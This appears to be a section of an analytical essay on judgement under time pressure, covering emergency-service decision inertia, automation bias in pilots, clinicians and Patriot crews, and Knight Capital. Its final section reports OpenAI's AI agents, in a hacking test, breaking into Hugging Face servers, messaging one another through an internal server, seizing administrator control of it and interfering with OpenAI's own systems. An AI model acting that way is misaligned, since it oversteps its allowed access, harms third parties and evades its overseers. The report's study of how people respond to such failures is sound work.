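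People can sometimes act safely before they have a diagnosis. The fire captain's order to leave was right whether the danger was below his men, above them or in the next room. Bainbridge similarly advises drilling operators in responses that stabilise a plant while they look for the cause. Such a response has to be safe under every explanation the person can't yet rule out. Firing at an unidentified aircraft doesn't meet this condition, even if a crew has learned to do it quickly.

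### Training for surprise

Casner advised airlines to stop practising emergencies in only one way and to sometimes surprise pilots. Landman (2018) tested a similar idea by comparing pilots trained on varied, unpredictable scenarios with pilots trained more predictably. The groups did about equally well in control tests, but the pilots with varied training handled an unexpected situation better. This supports the view that they had learned to recognise when a skill was needed, and had not simply become better pilots in general.

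Letting people watch a problem develop may also help. Landman (2023) had one group of pilots bring a simulated aircraft into a stall themselves, so they experienced the signs building up. Another group started in a paused stall and had to recover as soon as the simulator resumed. In a later surprise test, the first group pushed the nose down less aggressively, which the researchers considered better, but felt more time pressure. They also recognised the signs of a stall better, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. These mixed results leave open whether airlines should use simulator time to have pilots watch a problem develop or react to one already under way.

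Neither kind of training can cover every event. Crisis checklists brought gains in simulated operating rooms, but *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review funded by the FAA, argues that if-then checklists will eventually prove insufficient. As aircraft become more automated, they can get into more states than anyone can write procedures for. As automation handles the common emergencies, the remaining ones should also become rarer and stranger, so each crew will have less relevant experience to draw on. Hancock and colleagues want airlines to train pilots to adapt, but they acknowledge that adaptability is hard to teach and measure. An airline may therefore not find out whether this training works until a crew faces an event that nobody planned for.

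## Can quick judgement settle a choice between harms?

A commander may understand a situation well and still find it hard to act, because every option could hurt someone. Sending paramedics into a bombed building may save the wounded but expose the paramedics to a second bomb. Experience can help a commander predict what is likely to happen to each group, but it can't determine whose safety should come first. The choice becomes even harder when the police, fire and ambulance services all have to agree.

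### Thinking until the chance has gone

The psychologists Laurence Alison, Nicola Power and Neal Shortland have studied how emergency commanders and soldiers choose between harms. After more than 15 years of research with the emergency services, Alison, Power and colleagues (2015) reported in *Decision inertia* that even experienced people often took no action when a decision was hard. They called this decision inertia, a prolonged failure to commit to any option when all of them look bad. *Decision inertia in critical incidents* describes people repeatedly assessing the situation, thinking of options and evaluating them until they have lost the opportunity to act.

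Alison and colleagues distinguish inertia from avoiding a decision, when someone puts the problem aside for the time being. A person experiencing inertia works hard at the problem, although more thought has little or no chance of producing anything new.

Careful waiting can look the same from outside, but it has a purpose. Waiting makes sense if

p × g > c

Here p is the chance that new information will change the choice, g is how much better the new choice would be, and c is the expected harm from the delay. Suppose a commander can send crews into a bombed station now or wait five minutes for a report from police inside. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the report will change her order, and that the change would save two lives. The report would then save 0.4 lives on average, so she should wait only if she expects the delay to cause fewer than 0.4 deaths. If no report is coming,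 p is zero and waiting gains nothing. Nobody has such exact figures in an emergency, but a commander can still ask what she is waiting for and when it will arrive.

Researchers can judge this more easily than she can because they know whether useful information ever came. She may have had good reason to expect it.

### What commanders feared

In Power and Alison's *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences*, 31 commanders from north-west England each described a difficult decision that would have been very hard to reverse. Fifteen came from the fire service, 12 from the police and four from the ambulance service. All had served for at least 15 years, and the interviews lasted 99 minutes on average.

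The commanders wanted to save lives and to prevent harm, including harm to their own crews. These aims conflicted when a rescue was dangerous. Laboratory studies have found that people tend to judge harm caused by acting as worse than harm caused by doing nothing, which makes inaction feel safer. Inaction didn't feel safer to the commanders, because their job was to act. They worried about what would happen whether they sent people in or not. They also thought about later criticism of themselves, their teams and their organisations.

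Commanders found the choice harder when they didn't know whether to trust a colleague, or when they disagreed with one they trusted deeply. If they distrusted someone's ability, they simply gave the task to another person. They said that they overcame their hesitation by relying on their experience and remembering that the decision was their responsibility.

The interviews give a convincing account of why these choices felt hard. But Power and Alison did not ask how long anyone had delayed, so the interviews can't establish that fear of the consequences made commanders slower or that experience made them faster.

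### Fourteen agencies and an air crash

Alison and colleagues looked for the conditions that cause inertia in a two-day exercise with 194 experienced responders from 14 agencies. In the scenario, two aircraft had collided above a city airport and crashed, one into a block of flats and the other into a power station. Each agency had its own room, and senior commanders from all the agencies shared another. Participants sent written messages between rooms and marked each one as seeking information, stating a decision or reporting an action.

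On average, each agency sent 68 messages about its own organisation and 33 that involved another agency. Messages seeking information outnumbered those about actions by more than three to one. Five outside experts then picked out six issues on which the agencies needed to work together. The researchers expected cooperation to suffer when an issue had no deadline, involved more than two agencies, or lacked clear direction from the senior commanders.

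| Issue | Deadline? | Clear direction? | Share of messages that were between agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing out resources | No | No | 19 per cent |
| Sorting and moving casualties | No | No | 42 per cent |
| Failure of communication channels | Yes | No | 50 per cent |
| Evacuation because of smoke | Yes | No | 60 per cent |
| Location of a reception centre | No | Yes | 59 per cent |
| Handing control to the local authority | No | Yes | 78 per cent |

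The two issues with all three problems had the smallest shares of messages between agencies, and most of the messages about them sought information. The reception centre went better. Senior commanders agreed to open one and told the local authority to organise it, and the authority was soon dealing with the police over details such as where people could leave flowers. When smoke threatened the city, the commanders asked for updates on its direction and intensity but set no goal.

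The results suggest that a missing deadline does little harm when people know what they are trying to achieve. But there were only six issues, and the number of problems was not statistically significantly related to the amount of cooperation. The four issues without clear direction were also the four that involved more than two agencies, so either factor could explain the difference. The researchers measured messages, which are an indirect sign of delay, and could not count what the senior commanders said to one another in their shared room.

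### The fire engines at Manchester

At 10.31 pm on 22 May 2017, as a concert was ending, a suicide bomber set off a bomb in the foyer of the Manchester Arena, killing 22 people. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) gives a police estimate that 237 survivors had physical injuries, 91 of them serious or very serious. Police officers and a paramedic were in the foyer just over 20 minutes after the explosion, according to ITV News' *Arena inquiry* (2021). Jersey Evening Post's *Manchester Arena inquiry examines emergency response to suicide bombing* (2021) reports that firefighters did not arrive until two hours and six minutes after the explosion.

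The fire service's first decision was quick. According to the Fire Brigades Union's *Bomb attack Manchester Arena Kerslake review team report*, police told the fire control room within about five minutes that there had been an explosion and possibly gunfire. The fire service's duty liaison officer learned of it at 10.40 pm and followed the plan for a terrorist attack with firearms. He sent four fire engines to Philips Park fire station, three miles from the Arena. Two came from a station closer to the Arena, which national procedures treated as too close to be a meeting point. The officer could not reach the police duty officer by telephone, and he arrived at Philips Park at 11.40 pm.

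He had rejected a better option, a suggestion from a police inspector at the scene to meet at the cathedral car park near the Arena. The Independent's *Mobilising miles from scene ‘led to fire crews arriving two hours later’* reports the inquiry's finding that his decision led to the late arrival. His fear of gunmen was reasonable at first, but people at the Arena soon had better information. Andrea Bradbury, a retired counter-terrorism officer who was injured in the foyer, told the inquiry that she knew at once it was a bomb and never thought there was a gunman. She telephoned an on-call counter-terrorism officer three times to report what she had seen. She also feared a second bomb, so entering the foyer was still a risk. The fire crews were waiting where they could learn little about that risk.

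The Manchester Arena inquiry found that the fire service failed to arrive when it could have helped most, according to Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service called its own response "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective" in its *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*. The inquiry also concluded that better coordination and less aversion to risk might have saved one victim and possibly two, IFSEC Global reports. That conclusion covers all the emergency services, so it doesn't measure the harm done by the fire service's delay alone.

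Manchester is only partly a case of decision inertia. The officer chose the distant meeting point within minutes, using a prepared plan, and the harm came from keeping to it for so long. The wait that followed looks more like the air-crash exercise, because several services were involved, nobody had set a deadline and the police did not lead the response as their guidance required. But the crews were waiting for instructions, and there is little sign that anyone kept reweighing the options, although the cause of the delay made no difference to the casualties.

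The inquiry's chairman, Sir John Saunders, said the services should assess such risks together, and that if one knows more about the scene, the others need a good reason to reject its assessment. Under this rule, the fire service would have needed a reason to think the inspector was wrong in order to stay back, even if it wasn't certain whether there were gunmen.

### The steps that groups skipped

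In a British disaster, senior people from the emergency services, health bodies and government agencies meet to decide the overall strategy. Official guidance tells them to work through five steps:

1. Gather information.
2. Assess the risks and develop a working strategy.
3. Consider powers, policies and procedures.
4. Identify options and contingencies.
5. Take action and review what happened.

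Wilkinson (2020), in *Understanding how groups make strategic decisions in emergencies*, reports research with Cohen-Hatton and Honey on whether groups do this. They filmed 18 groups of six to ten people, each handling one of two simulated disasters. One was a fire at a chemical site. In the other, a train had hit a lorry carrying a hazardous substance, and the group had to decide whether to evacuate a caravan site. The group could not move everyone, and nobody knew how toxic the smoke was. Wilkinson coded what each group did throughout one meeting and counted how often it moved from one step to another.

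Posters on the walls showed the five steps, but the groups mostly ignored two of the steps, powers and options. After discussing strategy, a group went straight to action 4.7 times per meeting on average, and to options about once. Only three of the 18 groups ever went from strategy to powers, the official next step, and each did so once. The same two steps were rare in six meetings during Exercise Unified Response, a four-day exercise in London in 2016 that simulated a collapse at Waterloo station.

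Among the other three steps, some groups kept moving between information and strategy, while others moved more often to and from action. Groups that kept returning to information took more steps to reach a decision about evacuation, but they were no more likely to consider alternatives. Thirteen groups reached a decision about evacuation, ten in favour and three against. The other five had not necessarily failed, because in the chemical fire nobody had explicitly asked for that decision.

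Wilkinson suggests that the groups may have said little about powers because everyone already knew them, but he doubts that this explains the lack of options. He did not assess whether the decisions were good, and the scenarios had no single right answer. Fire commanders also rarely compare options, and Klein defends this. His defence is weaker here because Klein himself says comparison is more useful when people with different priorities disagree and must justify the result. These groups also had 45 minutes to an hour for each meeting, far longer than a commander has outside a burning house.

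Wilkinson recommends that groups bring in outsiders to challenge them and try the decision controls that commanders use. Nobody had formally tested those controls with such groups. Stating a goal and its likely consequences also may not prompt people to think of an alternative.

### Four minutes to declare a major incident

Responders can make some decisions in a large emergency without a meeting. Nunan, Palfreyman-Jones and colleagues (2020) analysed 92.5 hours of film from the first day of Exercise Unified Response in *The timeline of information exchange*. The film came from cameras worn by 20 London ambulance responders and evaluators. The exercise began at 10.10 am. A paramedic on a motorcycle arrived at 10.21 and declared a major incident at 10.25, which the researchers judged correct. A colleague had requested equipment and specialist teams by 10.26, and crews received instructions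 for sorting casualties at 10.27.

At Manchester, by contrast, the inquiry heard that Greater Manchester Police did not declare a major incident until after midnight. The London paramedic's task was easier because the exercise was planned and the disaster was visible on arrival. Even so, this kind of decision suits quick judgement. One person has the authority to make it, a standard list covers what to report, and a mistaken declaration mainly wastes resources, which the service can recall.

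Despite the paramedic's fast start, the ambulance service was slower when information had to pass between people. At 10.31 the same paramedic noticed a colleague's bicycle unattended outside the entrance, a sign that its rider might be hurt inside. The medic managing the scene did not act on this until 11.05. At the midday meeting, ambulance staff reported that searchers had found the rider dead, a simulated death in the exercise. The first command meeting was so crowded that not every agency could fit in the room, and a meeting at 5.31 pm repeated risks that everyone already knew.

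### Six days in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known case in which discussion seems to have improved a decision. On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy's advisers showed him photographs of Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. An air strike was the leading option that day, and Kennedy said the United States was certainly going to remove the missiles. Over the following days his advisers argued about the consequences of a strike. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile, a surprise attack would kill Soviet troops, and the Soviet Union might retaliate in Berlin. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead and announced it on 22 October. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

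Even if the blockade failed, Kennedy could still order a strike, whereas he could not have called one back once it began. Decades later, Americans learned that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. Kennedy's advisers did not know this, but the extra days gave them time to see that they could not control what followed an attack.

Kennedy had those days for discussion because the Soviet government did not yet know that he had found the missiles. But work on the sites continued during the delay, and some missiles became ready to fire. The crisis ended well, but a single case can't prove that the discussion was the reason.

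Groups can talk for days and still suppress important objections. Several of Kennedy's advisers in the missile crisis had supported the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs eighteen months earlier, and some had kept their doubts to themselves. The psychologist Irving Janis blamed groupthink, in which members value harmony so much that they stop examining the plan. During the missile crisis, Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that his advisers would speak more freely. Wilkinson thinks a similar wish for harmony may explain why the disaster groups considered so few options, and that people may speak up more readily if the chair welcomes it. Janis chose his cases knowing how they had ended, so they illustrate his explanation more than they test it. They still give leaders good reason to ask for objections before revealing a preference.

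### When to slow down

The strongest reason to deliberate is that an action's effects may be irreversible. Acting on a first idea is much safer when people can see the result and correct it. A fire commander who aims a hose at the wrong place can watch the smoke and move the hose, but the captain of the Vincennes could not recall his missiles.

Conflicting values also make it hard to settle a choice between harms quickly. A commander may learn from years of practice how likely a rescuer is to die in a damaged building, but that experience can't settle how much danger to rescuers is acceptable for the chance of saving a stranger. People with different responsibilities may disagree about that even when they all understand the facts correctly, so they need to hear one another's reasons.

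Commanders also have reason to compare options because they will have to explain to any public inquiry why they rejected the alternatives. But a commander who fears blame may keep gathering information mainly to protect herself, and the commanders in north-west England already worried about criticism. A short written note of the options and the reason for the choice would provide the explanation without prolonging the decision.

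People without relevant experience should slow down too, because they have little to base a first idea on. But talking it over may not help much if everyone in the discussion lacks that experience, as the fire chiefs at the burning oil station found.

All of this takes time, and the delay usually harms people other than those deciding. Lucy Jarvis, a concertgoer injured at Manchester, lay on the station floor for two hours before an ambulance took her to hospital. Commanders can limit the harm by deciding at the start what information would change their minds, how long they will wait for it and who will choose if it doesn't come. They can also separate the steps they can undo from those they can't. The Manchester fire engines could have gone to the cathedral car park while the services discussed whether to enter the Arena, and left if the danger had grown.

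That approach fails when waiting can cause irreversible harm. A casualty who is bleeding heavily may die while the crew discusses what to do, and a rescuer may die if the crew acts without that discussion. Neither quick judgement nor long debate will remove that choice, but the services can agree beforehand how much risk their crews should accept to save a life. The commander then has to judge only whether the danger at the scene exceeds that limit.

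## Do people catch a machine's wrong advice in time?

A commander who has to judge whether the danger at a scene exceeds an agreed limit may have a computer's estimate to go on, and if it is wrong, someone has to notice before acting on it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on AI systems. Psychologists use the term for two particular errors: following a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) and missing a problem because the machine did not report it (an error of omission). Wrong advice gives people something to check, but when the machine reports nothing, they have no prompt to look and may not realise that they have a decision to make.

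### Students watching gauges

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in a 1990s experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. In it, 80 students completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons whenever they passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red. They had ten seconds to react to a gauge before it returned to normal. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and map were always right.

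Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 65 per cent of the time, although the correct information was on the same screen.

On average, the students guessed that the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, so their errors did not come from thinking it was nearly perfect. Those who made more errors were more likely to agree that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map. The students gave these answers afterwards, so some may have been explaining their own mistakes.

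The aid still helped overall, as the average number of correct responses shows. (The figure for unaided students on the six wrong instructions follows from the others.)

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which its instruction was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

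The students gained about 11 correct responses where the aid worked and lost about 6 where it failed. If they had used a worse aid in the same way, it would have done more harm than good once it failed on about a fifth of events.

### The engine that wasn't on fire

Professionals also fail to catch a machine's mistakes, not only students, who have little training and nothing at stake. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots who flew highly automated aircraft. The pilots missed roughly half of the failures that the automation didn't report. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots before the flight of five other indicators of an engine fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine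 anyway.

On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right rule but had not applied it. Some also remembered signs of fire that had not been there, which made their decision look better supported than it was.

The pilots' answers on the questionnaire don't fit the explanation that they shut down the engine out of caution, though a needless shutdown may be the less dangerous mistake, because a real engine fire can spread quickly and an airliner can fly with one engine shut down. Aviation Today also reports a separate study in which 75 per cent of crews with automatic fault-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots using paper checklists. If the pilots had simply been cautious about fire, the two groups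 should have behaved more alike.

### What a deadline adds

None of these experiments compared people who had more time with people who had less. Later studies made that comparison and found conflicting results, which may depend partly on whether people see the advice before or after forming their own view.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises two experiments on AI advice under time pressure. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction of a student's performance at the start of each task. Those with less time were less likely to adjust far enough away from a wrong prediction. Cao and colleagues instead had people make their own judgement before they saw the AI's recommendation, and those with less time were less likely to accept it. People in a hurry apparently stay close to the first answer, whether it is the machine's or their own.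 None of the participants were experts in their task.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with suggestions from a working AI system, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the participants judged half the images against a ten-second countdown.

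The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the AI's suggestion:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |advice − final|)

A pathologist who first estimated 30 per cent, saw an AI suggestion of 50 and settled on 40 would score 0.5 for moving halfway to the AI's figure. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

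Although reliance was greater, automation bias as the researchers measured it was no more common. They counted cases in which someone first placed an image on the correct side of a medically important threshold, 25 per cent tumour cells, and then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7 per cent each. These errors averaged 28 percentage points from the true value under time pressure and 19 without it, but 38 cases are too few to establish a difference.

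The 7 per cent figure is hard to interpret. It understates how often a wrong suggestion overturned a correct answer, because it counts every AI-assisted judgement, including those where the AI was right or the pathologist had already been wrong. But it may also overstate the AI's influence, because some pathologists would have changed their estimates after two weeks even without AI.

Rosbach and colleagues do not think automation bias was the main problem. Participants seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first view, whether or not the suggestions were right. They followed the AI across the threshold only 67 times, and those changes corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. The AI still brought estimates closer to the truth on average. With the countdown, the average error was 12.2 points with the AI and 15.3 without it. Some of this gain may have come from practice,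 because everyone worked without the AI first.

An AI aid can help clinicians in an emergency even when it is sometimes wrong. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured patients and limited time to decide whether each needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians made more correct decisions when a simulated AI system summarised the patient's information and recommended a treatment than without it, although some of its recommendations were wrong. Everyone was short of time, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the deadline. But the result is a good reason not to switch such aids off in emergencies just because people sometimes follow bad advice.

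Language models can give wrong advice in fluent prose, which might make it harder to spot. In a randomised trial in 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from a language model. All the doctors had completed a course on using AI. Half received correct advice throughout, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent and the second about 73. If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, the second group scored about 23 percentage points lower on them. The trial had no group without advice, so some of the difference may reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from the errors. It also did not vary how much time the doctors had.

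### Who trusts too much and who too little

In an earlier experiment on trust in a military setting, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave some participants advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. The participants were members of the public, so the results are a better guide to new users than to trained operators.

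Knowing the job also offers a little protection. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made teaching decisions with suggestions from an AI. When the AI gave only its answer and that answer was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the public 76 per cent. Both groups did better on the same questions without the AI.

### Friendly aircraft over Iraq

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the jet seemed to be heading for the battery. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

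A British board of inquiry found several causes. The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles covered many types from around the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transmitter had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had little access to wider information about what was in the air. The army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

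Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and tens of thousands of friendly flights. The board recommended more human oversight.

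On the Vincennes, people misreported what the computer had recorded correctly, whereas the soldiers who fired at the Tornado believed a computer that was wrong. Their reliance on it may not have been unreasonable, because they had little else to go on. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that calling such errors "over-reliance" can misrepresent their causes and lead organisations to choose the wrong remedy. Organisations favour more training or new procedures, which don't address every cause. More vigilant soldiers would still have lacked a working signal from the Tornado and a good link to other units.

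### When following the machine is reasonable

People who defend relying on an aid argue that if it is usually right and checking it takes time, a sensible person will often accept its answer. This will produce some bad outcomes, but so would any other policy, and the students with the aid did better overall than those without it.

Suppose an operator has to classify 1,000 radar contacts as friendly or hostile in a hurry. An automated aid is right 95 per cent of the time, and she would be right 80 per cent of the time without it. She would make 50 errors if she always accepted the aid's answer and 200 if she always relied on her own judgement.

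If her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's, she will disagree with it 230 times. In 190 of those cases the aid is right (20 per cent of 950), and in 40 she is right (80 per cent of 50). So if she knows only that they disagree, she should follow the aid, which is right in 83 per cent of the disagreements. Overriding helps only if she can pick out enough of the 40:

change in correct answers = 40h − 190f

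She does better than the aid alone only if her override rate in the 40 cases where it is wrong is more than 4.75 times her rate in the 190 where it is right. Suppose she overrides it only when a second sensor contradicts it. If the sensor contradicts it in 30 of the 40 cases and 19 of the 190, she gets 11 more answers right than the aid alone. If the sensor contradicts it in 30 of the 40 and 38 of the 190, she gets 8 fewer right.

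She therefore needs a sign that appears much more often when the aid is wrong than when it is right. Feeling confident is enough only if she feels confident in a far larger share of the 40 cases than of the 190. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, similarly defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Her task gets harder if something such as a faulty radar misleads both her and the aid. If she is right in only 25 of the 50 cases where the aid is wrong, but still right 800 times overall, h has to be more than seven times f.

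The objection is weaker when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the aid classifies a contact as hostile and she thinks it is friendly. If hostile and friendly contacts are equally common and the aid is equally accurate for both, the odds are still 190 to 40 that the aid is right. But if shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than 4.75 times as bad as letting a hostile one through, her disagreement alone is enough reason to hold fire.

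An aid that is accurate overall may also be wrong in many of its warnings. For example, a system might recognise all ten enemy missiles in a war and mistake only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. After 40,000 friendly flights, it has classified 99.99 per cent of objects correctly, but four of its 14 missile warnings are false. A crew that fires on every warning because the system is almost always right will be firing at a friendly aircraft more than a quarter of the time. It is reasonable to rely on a usually correct aid only if it is usually correct about the particular kind of advice it is giving.

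### Remedies that survive a deadline

A useful remedy has to help the operator find the aid's mistakes without using up the time she needs to act on them.

People can judge for themselves before they see the advice, so that their answer is independent and a disagreement can alert them to a possible mistake. But Mastrianni and colleagues report that delaying the advice or requiring a first decision can make people less likely to accept it, whether the advice is right or wrong. They also cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's advice first.

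In their own trauma experiment, however, clinicians often formed a view while the patient's details were still coming in, and the AI's recommendation appeared only at the end. Many used it to check their own decision, and neither form of AI support slowed them down. People can therefore judge first even under a deadline if they are already following the event. This is much less practical for someone who starts paying attention only when the alarm sounds, as people who supervise machines often do.

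There is more direct evidence for a forced pause when time is available. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, people with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions, and Hou and colleagues cite other studies in which time to consider the AI's advice reduced blind agreement. In an emergency, a pause is worth the delay only if people can use it to get better information. The Tornado's changing flight path might have given the soldiers that information within seconds, but if a real missile had been coming, they could have died because of the pause.

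Thinking longer does not guarantee thinking more independently. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people facing higher stakes took longer to decide but tended to follow wrong AI advice more often. The second result was only a trend, and the experiment did not force anyone to pause. Still, it is a reason to give people something specific to check during a pause instead of just telling them to think harder.

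Holding people accountable takes no time during the emergency, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance and found no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. Asking people to justify each decision also adds work. Mastrianni and colleagues mention eye doctors who disliked a system partly because it required them to do this.

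Showing operators which answers are uncertain is more promising, because they can take in a simple warning at a glance. Suppose the aid in the radar example flags 100 of its 1,000 answers as doubtful, and 40 of its 50 errors are among them. If the operator decides those 100 herself and is right 80 per cent of the time, the two together will be right 970 times, 20 more than the aid alone. But the flagged contacts are probably hard for her too, and if she is right on only 60 of them, the gain disappears. The aid also has to flag the answers that are likely to be wrong. A system with overly broad criteria, like the Patriot's, could make the same mistake without displaying a warning.

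Long explanations are a poor substitute for such a warning, because they take time to read and may not help a hurried operator tell good advice from bad. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI's predictions more when a language model explained them, but much of the increase came when the predictions were wrong. Accuracy hardly changed, and the most persuasive explanations made people slower.

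Skitka also tested remedies that organisations could put in place beforehand. In a second experiment with 144 students, adding a partner to watch the same screen did not reduce either kind of error. Neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction, or telling students in training that they had to check. Explaining the two errors and how to avoid them did reduce one kind, following wrong instructions. Students given this explanation followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after normal training. A deadline doesn't rule out this remedy, because people learn it in advance, but these students still followed over 40 per cent of the wrong instructions.

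None of these measures reduced how many events students missed when the aid was silent. A second alarm could help if it uses different sensors and software, so that the same fault is unlikely to silence both. It would also signal when the operator should look, which a reminder to stay alert does not do.

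## Which judgements can people make in time in an AI crisis?

A second alarm helps only if somebody reads and acts on it. Regulators or the companies involved have published timelines for a few real failures of automated systems, so we can compare how long people took to notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the system.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software error cost the American stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The software was a conventional trading program rather than AI, but it acted faster than anyone at the firm could follow. The main public record is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the American stock-market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

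Eight servers sent Knight's orders to the market. A technician had put new code on seven of them and missed the eighth. On that server, incoming orders activated a disused function that no longer tracked how many shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

The first sign came at 8.01 am, 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began sending staff e-mails that named the disused function. It had sent 97 by the opening. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. But that account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit and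 fell behind when trading was heavy.

The technology team then looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse, because the old function was still on those servers too, and more orders activated it.

Undoing the latest change is a natural response when software misbehaves, and it would have been right if the new code had been at fault. Disconnecting the servers from the market would have worked whatever the fault was. The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect servers. The SEC's order does not record who finally decided to stop, or at what minute.

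Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, which stopped trading when results went past a limit. The account where the unwanted positions built up on 1 August had a limit of $2 million, but that limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, or roughly $2.5 million for each second of the failure. If all the trades went through that account, an automatic stop at its limit would have acted within about a second. A limit that low might also have halted trading on ordinary days, which is the usual objection to automatic stops.

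### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI later published a technical report with a detailed timeline.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. Responders traced this to a hacking test and found that the agents were using an internal server to leave one another messages. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Late on 4 July, the server failed under the load, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline that day, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

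The break-in came the following weekend, when agents ran their first known command on a Hugging Face server at 16.07 on Saturday 11 July (all OpenAI's times are in UTC). Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access to several groups of the company's servers. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

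At 12.03 on 19 July, OpenAI received another alert, this time about agents interfering with OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17.37, more than five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. The two companies realised only then that they were probably investigating the same event.

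According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but their analysis covered only 7 to 13 July. The accounts of the decision of 27 June and the response of 19 and 20 July therefore come from OpenAI itself. A company has little reason to invent a missed warning, but it may describe its later response too favourably.

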